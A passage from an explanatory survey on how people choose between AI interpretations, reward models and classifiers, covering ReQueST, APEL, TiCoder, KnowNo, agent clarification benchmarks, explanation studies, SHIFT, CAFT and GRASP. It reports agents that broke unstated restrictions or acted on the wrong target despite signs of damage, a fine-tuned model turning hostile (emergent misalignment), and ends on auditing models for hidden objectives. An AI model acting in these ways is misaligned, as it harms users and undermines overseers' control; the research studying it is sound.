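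Random routes in random environments did about as well as CRED in the simulated delivery task, but worse with real people. The random routes didn't have to reach the destination, so they were more varied and gave the artificial users more to compare, but real people found them harder to interpret. As with the car examples, a question that would be informative if an ideal chooser answered it can work poorly with people.

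### Inventing behaviour for people to judge

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that makes up the behaviour people judge. ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment works, then uses it to generate clips of things that no agent has done. People grade the events in these clips as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program trains several reward models on the grades. It generates each new clip to find behaviour that the reward models disagree on, behaviour they rate very highly, behaviour they rate very badly, or behaviour unlike anything already graded.

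The researchers illustrate the first purpose with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a runaway train onto another track. One candidate reward function minimises deaths, and the other forbids actively harming anyone. Both lead to the same choice whenever the other track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it, and ordinary experience might contain only such cases. ReQueST would generate a case with several people on the current track and a smaller number, but at least one, on the other.

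People still give grades, but the highly rated clips also show them what the reward model currently treats as success, so they can correct a mistake before any agent acts on it.

In one test, agents trained near a goal and then started near a trap that they had almost no chance of reaching in training. ReQueST could generate positions inside the trap for users to grade, and its agents never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. However, the users were all simulated and could grade any picture correctly, however strange. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when its clips had to be physically possible, and this constraint would probably matter even more with real people.

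Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later tried it with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena so that the program could learn to simulate it. Contractors spent another 10 hours grading simulated clips by drawing curves to show how good each moment was. On average, the resulting agents ate two of the arena's three apples. In the version where agents could fall off the edge, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of those falls happened while the contractors were exploring.

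The contractors were told to draw the curve higher the closer the agent was to an apple. An agent that maximised this reward would have walked up to an apple and stood beside it forever. The researchers noticed the problem and added a large bonus for eating the apple. The experts in Hungry-Thirsty ran into the same problem when they used rewards to rate states.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Some differences between reward functions never show up in behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions can fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with infinite data. This is often harmless. Doubling every cost in the delivery example wouldn't change the robot's route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)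 points out that a learner doesn't need the exact reward function if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome.

This ambiguity isn't always harmless, though. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that comparisons of clips can fail to separate reward functions with different best policies. Suppose two reward functions each give a robot 10 points for leaving a maze, but the first subtracts a point per step and the second adds one. A person compares two five-step clips, one in which the robot reaches the exit and one in which it wanders. The first function gives the clips 5 and −5, and the second gives them 15 and 5. The difference is 10 either way, so the standard model of preferences predicts the same answer for both functions, as it would for any other pair of clips of equal length. But a robot trained on the first function leaves as quickly as it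 can, while one trained on the second has a reason to stay in the maze forever.

Here, choosing between trained agents works better than grading clips. Anyone who watched both robots for long enough would see that one of them never leaves. For the delivery robots, though, watching for longer wouldn't help unless one of the trips included the right kind of shortcut.

Machines have the same difficulty when they watch people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee, and who sometimes moves the cup close to a laptop and sometimes keeps it far away. The person may not mind how close the cup gets, or may have been too busy keeping it upright to think about the laptop. In the researchers' model, if the person paid no attention to the laptop, the demonstrations are equally probable however much the laptop matters, so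 the robot can't learn from them how much it matters.

One robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been paying attention to them. It then names those features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the unclear feature than when they only watched what it had learned to do.

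## Can people choose the right reading of their own instructions?

Even a database request as seemingly clear as "Who is the youngest person?" has two readings when several people share the lowest age. One query sorts everyone by age and returns the first name, while another returns everyone with the lowest age. A language model can write both queries, and the person who made the request can then choose between them.

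They could choose directly, by reading the two queries or a description of each. Or they could answer a question that separates them, such as what the answer should be for this table:

| Name | Age |
|---|---|
| Ana | 19 |
| Ben | 19 |
| Carla | 23 |

The first query returns Ana, and the second returns Ana and Ben. Anyone who picks "Ana and Ben" has chosen the second query without reading any code. If Ben were 20, both queries would return only Ana, and the question would be useless.

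The indirect question also helps when one reading is a mistake. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One query makes a list of cat owners' first names and a list of dog owners' first names, then returns the names on both lists. Even an expert could easily miss the error in the query. But if Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", which is plainly wrong because neither student has both pets.

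### Students who chose database queries

Zhong and colleagues built APEL, a system that asks questions of this kind. The language model Codex writes many queries for each request. APEL merges those that behave alike, keeps the 16 most frequent, and uses their frequencies as starting probabilities. To find a table that tells these queries apart, it generates many large random databases, keeps the one with the highest expected information gain, and removes records about 5% at a time while trying to preserve that gain. The final tables had about eight records on average.

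The person sees the request, the table, up to six possible answers and "none of the above". At first, APEL assumes that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. Suppose the two readings of "youngest person" start out equally likely and there are three options, including "none of the above". The right answer then has a 0.8 probability of being picked and each of the others has 0.1, so one answer raises the probability of the chosen reading from 50% to 89%. APEL stops once a query passes 90%, so it would ask another question. A second answer favouring the same reading would raise its probability to 98%.

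Eleven university students who had never used the database language SQL tried this on 240 requests from Spider, a standard collection of requests and queries. The table shows how often each method produced a correct query.

| Difficulty of the request | Codex's first choice | Students using APEL | Spider's original experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% |
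| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% |

The students matched the experts overall, but they had help from Codex, whose candidates included a correct query for 88% of the requests. The experts wrote their queries without a language model. They also favoured short queries that the models of the time could learn easily, and they tended to ignore ties. Two of the researchers used APEL to decide which queries were correct. This may have favoured APEL, although Spider's corresponding author endorsed their corrections.

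Individual students picked the right answer only 72% of the time, even with such small tables. APEL did better than Codex because it combined answers from two or three students per request with Codex's guesses. Some of the mistakes probably happened because the students were interpreting other people's requests. One request was to count Kyle's friends, and the database could contain two students named Kyle. The students wasted time guessing which Kyle the writer meant, but the writer would presumably know.

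Small tables also provide less information. In a simulation that assumed the person never made mistakes, one question about a small table led to the right query 81% of the time, compared with 86% for one question about Spider's own databases. But those databases averaged more than 33,000 records, too many for anyone to check. With up to three questions about small tables, the success rate rose to 91%.

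### Programmers who approved tests

People who can program have a similar problem when an assistant offers them several versions of a function. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a method in which a language model writes both candidate programs and tests. Each test states what a program should return for some input. TiCoder shows the person the test that splits the candidates most evenly, then discards the candidates that conflict with their answer. For a function that should accept two lowercase words joined by an underscore, it might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the person says no, TiCoder discards every program that accepts it.

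Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, one with each kind of help. They had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct.

| Help | Average correctness | Reported mental load (0 to 100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Approving or rejecting tests | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Supplying the output for each test | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

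Of the two versions of TiCoder, only the one in which participants approved or rejected tests significantly improved correctness. Both versions reduced mental load, and neither significantly changed how long participants took. The researchers had chosen tests that would remove at least one faulty program, and they explained each task until the participant understood it. The study therefore shows that tests help people find a program that fits an intention they already understand.

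One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone approved the test when it displayed 0 as the output, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a 3 if the test had displayed it. But in another task, everyone correctly rejected a test that accepted "Hello_world".

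A wrong answer does more harm in TiCoder than in APEL, because TiCoder deletes any program that conflicts with an answer and the person can no longer choose it. APEL only lowers the probability of a conflicting query, so later answers can raise it again.

### Which question to ask

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to requests in general. A language model writes several solutions that fit the request and several possible questions. For each question, the program works out which answer each solution fits, then it asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly. With 20 solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them 10 to 10 provides one bit of information, and one that splits them 19 to 1 provides about 0.29 bits.

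The researchers tested this method with an animal guessing game and with programming problems. It worked better than asking the model directly for a good question, but the advantage was smaller for more capable models, and today's models are far more capable than those tested. The method also worked better when the program treated all the sampled animals as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities, so the reading a model finds most natural may not be the one the user meant.

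In the programming problems, asking for a function's output led to more accurate code than asking for a yes or no, and TiCoder's simulations had the same result. But programs answered the questions in both cases, and programs don't make careless mistakes. With real programmers, TiCoder worked better on average with yes-or-no questions, because people made more mistakes when they had to work out the output themselves.

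### A robot that offers several actions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds two bowls, one plastic and one metal. In the paper's method, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible actions. The program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a probability. KnowNo then discards every option whose probability is below a threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them.

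The researchers set the threshold using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose they want to keep the right option at least 85% of the time. They collect 400 example situations, note the probability the model gave the right option in each, and rank these probabilities from highest to lowest. The 341st becomes the threshold. In a new situation of the same kind, the right option's probability is equally likely to fall in any of 401 places in this ranking. The chance that it reaches the threshold is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. In practice, they set the threshold slightly lower, which keeps more options, to be 99% confident that the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected.

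The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because a worse model just leads to longer menus and more questions. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of situations with the language model PaLM 2, and would have asked in 86% with GPT-3.5. With PaLM 2, the robot chose a correct action 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked.

However, 85% is an average over all situations, so the robot could do well with apples and badly with metal bowls. The guarantee also fails if the home differs from the examples or if the person chooses wrongly. If people chose wrongly as often as APEL's students did, and the robot asked 67% of the time, a guaranteed 85% success rate could fall to about 66%. Ren and colleagues assume that people always help correctly and leave human error to future work.

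### How often assistants ask, and whether it helps

None of these methods helps if an assistant picks one reading and starts work. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, with parts of the instructions made vague or left out. The models ran in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth.

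When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on using certain data, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the restriction every time they finished. It may be unfair to expect an agent to ask about a rule that nobody mentioned, but only 34% of runs succeeded even when the instructions mentioned a restriction vaguely. The researchers estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but only about 3 when the restrictions were unclear.

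Other tests find that agents guess too often. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75% to 89% of tasks with complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent set-ups on instructions for running computer systems. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous, and signs that an action could do widespread damage had little effect on them.

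Training can improve this. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. Some commercial agents already offer people choices between approaches. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports from the same research that 35% of these pauses were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. These figures don't measure how often Claude should have asked and didn't.

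Answers to clarifying questions can greatly improve an agent's results. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found improvements of up to 74% when agents could ask about vague software issues. *SWE-Clar*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), used 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The table shows how often two smaller models delivered software that passed every test.

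| What the agent could find out | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the client's first request and files | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked while coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Agents did better when they asked questions before coding than when they asked during it, possibly because agents that did both at once confused their earlier assumptions with the client's answers. But agents also stopped asking too early. When they began to code, the nine models tested had typically obtained full information on only 34% to 54% of the missing requirements. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks.

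A language model played the client. Although it had the complete requirements, its first draft was wrong for about 300 of the 4,418 questions. A second model checked the replies before the agent saw them and caught most of these errors. A real client has no such checker and may not have the complete requirements.

### What the questions cost

TiCoder's questions added no significant time because they saved people from reading faulty code, but people in that study were already concentrating on the task. An agent that works alone for an hour before asking a question interrupts whatever the person is doing by then. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on architecture or security.

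If an interruption takes 15 minutes and a wrong reading would waste two hours, a question is worth asking only when the agent has more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong, even if the person always answers correctly. The threshold is much lower when the mistake would be deleting the wrong database.

Unwanted questions also annoy people. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers for five days while an assistant offered help at certain moments, including after an ambiguous prompt. One participant said the offers felt "like advertisement". In APEL, one question required students to add 170,115 and 50,456. Some of the students found their task boring and said they wouldn't want to do it again.

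Agents can save users effort by asking fewer and better questions. *ClarEval* (2026) tested eleven coding agents and found that they often questioned users inefficiently. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) runs the alternative programs to find choices that would change what the software does, so it can skip questions that make no difference. It chose questions more accurately than existing coding agents did, but the researchers have yet to measure how much effort it saves developers.

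### When the menu shapes the wish

In the experiments with APEL, TiCoder, KnowNo and SWE-Clar, the researchers had decided which readings were right before anyone answered a question. Real users may not have a right reading in mind. Someone who asks for the youngest person may never have thought about ties, and so form a preference only when they see the menu. A program that treats their answer as evidence of an existing wish will then be too confident, and whoever wrote the menu will have influenced what they want.

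Some evidence supports this objection. In the freelance conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request appeared after the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients may have worked out what they wanted as they talked, although others may have known from the start and not mentioned it. The TiCoder test that displayed 0 is more direct evidence that an option can change people's answers. That question had a correct answer, and people may be even easier to sway when there isn't one.

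*Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as ask about them. Participants imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as neckline and material. They could respond in several ways, which showed which features each person had a settled preference about and which they didn't. An assistant could also check whether a user has a settled preference before it treats an answer as a fact about them.

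One reply to the objection is that forming a preference while choosing from a menu is often harmless or even useful. A person who learns that ages can tie, and then decides what to do about it, makes a better-informed choice than their original one. Not asking would also influence their wishes, because the agent would choose a reading for them and they might accept the result without learning that there was an alternative.

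The harder case is when someone's choice depends on how the options are presented. Suppose a person has no view on ties and picks whichever option comes first 70% of the time. After one answer, APEL's initial formula would assign 89% probability to a preference that this person doesn't have. APEL displays its options in random order, which stops the order from favouring one reading across many people, but one answer isn't enough to establish that a particular person has no preference. If APEL repeated the question with the order reversed, this person would contradict themselves 58% of the time, provided they had forgotten their first answer.

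When an assistant knows that a person hasn't settled on a preference, it can explain what depends on the choice. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers, finds that systems already use different strategies for different kinds of incomplete intent. In the human study *Is That Clear?* (2026), every question offered two options and gave a benefit and a drawback of each. This format makes it harder to present one option as obviously better, but whoever writes the question still decides which two options to include and which drawbacks to mention.

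## Can people pick the sounder of two models from explanations?

The choice between two trained models depends on facts about the models as well as on what the person wants. One classifier may recognise a disease from the lungs in an X-ray, and another from a label in the corner. The sounder classifier is the one whose cues will still work in another hospital. To choose between them, a person needs evidence about how each one works, which usually comes as explanations of individual answers.

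### Choosing a text classifier by its reasons

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested such choices in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), using two classifiers that sorted posts from newsgroups, which were early internet forums, into Christianity and atheism. One classifier learned from the original posts, where headers and author names often revealed the answer. The other learned from a version from which people had removed many of these clues by hand. The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to find out which classifier was sounder.

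| Classifier learned from | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on the web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the better score on the usual test. Instead of these scores, participants saw six posts with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, each explanation limited to six words. They then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, and knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants.

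LIME, the method the paper introduced, produced the explanations. It makes many altered copies of a post, for instance by deleting words, and records how the classifier's answer changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum of words that approximates the classifier's answers for posts close to the original. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. Another program picked the six posts so that their explanations covered the most influential words with little repetition. When both programs were used, participants chose the better classifier 89% of the time, according to a blog summary also titled *Why should I trust you?* (2016). They did clearly worse when the posts were picked at random.

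By the earlier formula, a choice with 89% accuracy carries about 0.50 bits, compared with 0.07 for the practitioners who read pairs of reward functions without help. The tasks were very different, but it probably mattered that participants didn't have to add anything up, and that an author's name plainly has nothing to do with religious belief. The design also made the choice easier, because the two classifiers differed in exactly the features someone had already judged unsuitable, and participants only had to share that judgement.

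Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, then showed the same answers again with explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

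The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of this change may have come from a second look. The ten pictures also included a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, and the classifier got both wrong. Nearly half of the students worked out from its predictions alone that it was relying on snow.

### Warning signs that people did not act on

Four years later, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reported a less encouraging result. The researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions, and heat maps highlighting the parts of each photograph that most influenced the prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

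A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of heat map. A model that relied on an irrelevant cue got 2, 2 and 3, and the individual ratings varied widely. Most participants noticed that the heat maps for this model did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

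The heat maps were probably accurate. In a separate test, the researchers trained a classifier on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. It could sort backgrounds with no animals in them into the two groups with 97% accuracy, and the heat maps correctly emphasised the background. People can therefore receive accurate evidence of a fault and still hesitate to reject the model.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then examined how much it helps to know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They gave a similar rating task to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They explicitly warned one randomly selected group about the irrelevant cues that a model might use. The table gives median ratings.

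| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, participants gave the flawed model a middling 3, whichever kind of explanation they saw. When warned, only those who saw scores for named concepts rejected it. To produce these scores, the user lists concepts, such as "hospital tag", and the program measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each one. The method can therefore reveal only cues that someone has listed.

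The researchers also tested the explanations without human judges, using models that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands. They had pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of all the youngest children, so that the flawed model learned to rely on it. Heat maps highlighted the tag on X-rays that had it, but they also tended to do so for a sound model that ignored the tag. On X-rays without the tag, the heat maps did not reliably show that anything was wrong. A blurred background was even harder to detect, and even the concept scores were poor at detecting it when blur was on the list.

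*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well all kinds of explanation can do this. The score doesn't measure whether a person would notice the cue.

The LIME participants had no warning either, yet most of them chose correctly. One likely reason is that it's clear what a highlighted word refers to, whereas a patch of a photograph could be highlighted for its shape, colour or texture. (Heat maps also did worst in the Ms. Pacman study.) Another is that the LIME participants compared two models, while the quality testers rated models on an absolute scale. With heat maps, the unwarned group's median rating was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the flawed one, so testers might have picked the sound model more often than not if Adebayo and colleagues had asked them to choose between the two, which they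 didn't.

### Where the balance lies now

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the more cautious view. They show that people easily misread explanations or trust the wrong ones, though they give no reason to doubt that people can choose well when an explanation shows a cue they recognise as irrelevant.

Even single words can be hard to interpret. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studies words that help a classifier detect fake reviews, though it isn't obvious why. Participants who saw such words highlighted often invented reasons that varied from person to person and were frequently wrong. When a language model suggested broader language patterns behind the words, eight participants began to reason about the patterns instead. They examined the suggestions carefully but tended to accept the ones that agreed with their own rules of thumb. People choosing among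 several explanations could therefore pick the most plausible one when the true one is odd.

Extra material can also make a bad model look better. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), 83 people assessed a biased model in three groups of 27 or 28. One group saw a basic explanation, another also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and the third saw still more padding. The researchers concluded that this "trust junk" led to unjustified support for the model. This is especially relevant here because accuracy statistics would also have favoured the worse of the two LIME classifiers.

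*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on vision models, describes experiments in which people studied a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Their predictions were less accurate with uninformative explanations than with no explanations.

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) set a task much closer to LIME's, in which people who were not AI experts chose the most accurate of three image classifiers from five explained examples. Explanations don't always help with this choice, so the researchers picked images for which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations. Anyone who understood the explanations could then choose correctly. This tests comprehension well, but a real user wouldn't have someone to pick the examples.

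### When the two models always agree

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which model was sounder because they could test both on suitable data. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers what happens when nobody has such data. It starts with a real case in which networks learned to detect a viral infection in chest X-rays partly from the markers that show left and right. Heat maps correctly showed that the networks used these markers, but they highlighted them in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs. Nothing in the maps showed that only the patches were medically meaningful.

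Suppose an irrelevant cue and a genuine one both match the diagnosis in every available patient. A model that uses one cue will have the same test record as a model that uses the other, so we can't use those records to tell them apart. Testing the models on other patients helps only if the cues disagree in some of those patients.

In 2024, the AI researcher Sam Marks defined a version of this problem, "discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers". Two classifiers give the same output for every input in a set of ambiguous data, but only one produces those outputs in the intended way, and it will do better on the full range of cases. The task is to identify that classifier, optionally using the classifiers' internal activity, but without any labelled example on which they disagree.

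Grading can't distinguish the two classifiers, because they never differ on the available data. Marks also defines a relaxed version of the problem, which allows unlabelled examples from the new setting, like those that the CoinRun algorithm and DivDis used. The hard version has no such examples, so a program can't select the most informative one for a person to label.

### Removing the features that a person rejects

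*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), on which Marks was a lead researcher, presents SHIFT, a method for a simple case of the hard version. SHIFT edits a single flawed classifier instead of choosing between two. In the earlier LIME experiments, crowd workers marked words that the worse text classifier should ignore, and the program retrained it without them. After three rounds totalling about 11 minutes, the classifier did much better on the new web pages. SHIFT does something similar with features inside a model.

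It finds these features with sparse autoencoders, the kind of network Movva and colleagues trained on pairs of answers. Here the autoencoders represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as female pronouns.

The researchers trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using biographies of male professors and female nurses. "Professor or nurse" and "man or woman" fitted these biographies equally well. They then applied SHIFT:

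1. A program identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on these biographies.
2. The researchers inspected each feature by reading passages that activated it strongly and checking which words it made more or less likely.
3. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the person's profession, mostly because they concerned gender, and switched them off.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biographies with those features still off.

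They tested the results on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender about half the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
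| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on labelled biographies of all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

We can calculate from the first two columns that the original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. Switching off the 55 features changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%. The edit made the classifier slightly worse on the only kinds of biography in its training data, just as cleaning the newsgroup posts lowered the text classifier's ordinary test score. A developer who chose the version that scored higher on data like the training set would have kept the original classifier.

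For comparison, the researchers used labelled biographies from all four groups to find the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender, and switched those off instead. Average accuracy for profession was again 88.5%, but the worst group's fell to 62.9%, so people choosing features by reading them did better for that group than a program using the labels. Their success depended on having features they could read. When the researchers tried the same with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

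### How far to trust those judgements

The researchers made all 67 judgements themselves, and they had built the classifier to confuse profession with gender. So they knew the cue in advance, like the people who received Adebayo's warning, and gender is an unusually easy cue to recognise. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, but the experiment didn't test how well someone without it would do. Sorting the features would also be much harder if, say, some stood for what is true and others for what people believe.

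One could object that the researchers gave themselves access to the cases missing from the training biographies, because they interpreted the features using the Pile, a large collection of general text that presumably mentions plenty of male nurses. They used no labels from the Pile, and a reader who had only the training biographies could probably still recognise a feature for female pronouns. However, that reader couldn't rule out that the feature responds to "she" only when "she" is a nurse. That possibility is far-fetched, but with subtler features, a similar restriction might be the whole difference between a sound model and a flawed one.

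*DECODE* (2026), a study of experts who labelled features, gives an example of a strange boundary between two features. One responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state". The other responded only to "state". The automatic descriptions of both were accurate, and the expert discovered the arbitrary division only by reading them side by side. People using SHIFT judge features one at a time, so they could miss a fault like this.

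Suggested descriptions also influenced the experts in *DECODE*. One couldn't work out what a feature meant, borrowed the suggestion "careful examination of records", and then noticed that several of the examples didn't fit it. Another read the suggestions before the examples, and the suggestions anchored that expert's interpretation. Showing the examples before the suggestions could reduce this effect.

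Few tests let outsiders choose what to remove. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer-science graduate students did this for image classifiers that base their answers on a set of concepts. Over six sessions, the students marked the concepts they considered spurious in four tasks, two of which used bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. This is closer to how a developer would use SHIFT, although the volunteers were few and knew a good deal about computing.

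People also can't remove what the autoencoder has missed. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) made two more maps of the biography classifier, one with a general autoencoder and one with an autoencoder specialised to the subject. Both maps include error terms, which are parts of the model's activity that affect the answer but that the autoencoder's features don't capture. Someone who inspects every feature on either map will therefore still miss some of what influences the classifier.

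A program can test some suspicions before a person has to judge them. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that proposes shortcuts a text classifier might be using and then checks whether it relies on each one. For a cue associated with some label, the program finds texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, it is probably following the cue. The program then runs a second check on those cues, using altered texts. But the first check needs labelled texts in which the cue and the label conflict. It could not have been used on the biographies in the SHIFT experiment, which contained no such texts because every woman was a nurse.

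### Blocking a concept during training

SHIFT repairs a classifier after it has learned the wrong thing, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a 2025 method, tries to stop a language model from learning the wrong thing during training. Someone first labels a direction in the model's internal activity that represents an unwanted concept. CAFT then removes that direction throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without it.

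The main test case is an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it also began giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. This is another case of underspecification, because both "write insecure code" and "behave like a malicious person" fit the training examples. The effect did not appear when the researchers presented the same kind of code as teaching material.

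In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of CAFT with their own method, GRASP. The two versions differ in how they split up the model's activity before anyone labels it. Task success here means writing insecure code as instructed, which the model did 39.9% of the time before this training.

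| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoders | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Both versions of CAFT reduced misalignment but made the model somewhat worse at the task. The version with sparse autoencoders removed less than half of the misalignment, so features that suit one problem may do worse on another. The middle column leaves out incoherent answers, which makes a large difference. With them included, the rate is 59.1% for ordinary training and still zero for GRASP. There are no such figures for CAFT.

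GRASP doesn't need labels. It trains the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in how the weights changed. It then discards that model and trains again from the start, blocking any change along that pattern. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that people often don't know in advance what a model will learn by accident, so they can't label it. They also object that CAFT removes a concept entirely, even where the model has a legitimate use for it.

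GRASP can find an unwanted concept without a person choosing it, but it assumes that the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify this by arguing that a task such as writing insecure code is spread over many subtopics, while a persona is the same in every example and differs more from what the model would have predicted. They selected datasets where this was plausible. If a company instead trained a model on uniformly cheerful customer service, the strongest pattern might be the cheerfulness it wanted. The researchers also suggest that a developer can inspect the pattern and judge whether it is worth removing, in which case a person is still choosing.

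GRASP also worked less well on text written by real people. The researchers trained a small model on financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the documents leaned to the political right. Without GRASP, the model's probability of giving right-leaning answers to unrelated political questions rose from 33.6% to 47.3%. With GRASP, it rose to 39.7%, which is just under half the increase. A variant of CAFT that blocked a pattern found without labels reduced the figure only to 45.9%.

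### Investigating a model without a menu

In the SHIFT experiment, a program provided a list of 67 features to judge. Investigators often have no such list and must think of the possibilities themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to test how well investigators could do this.

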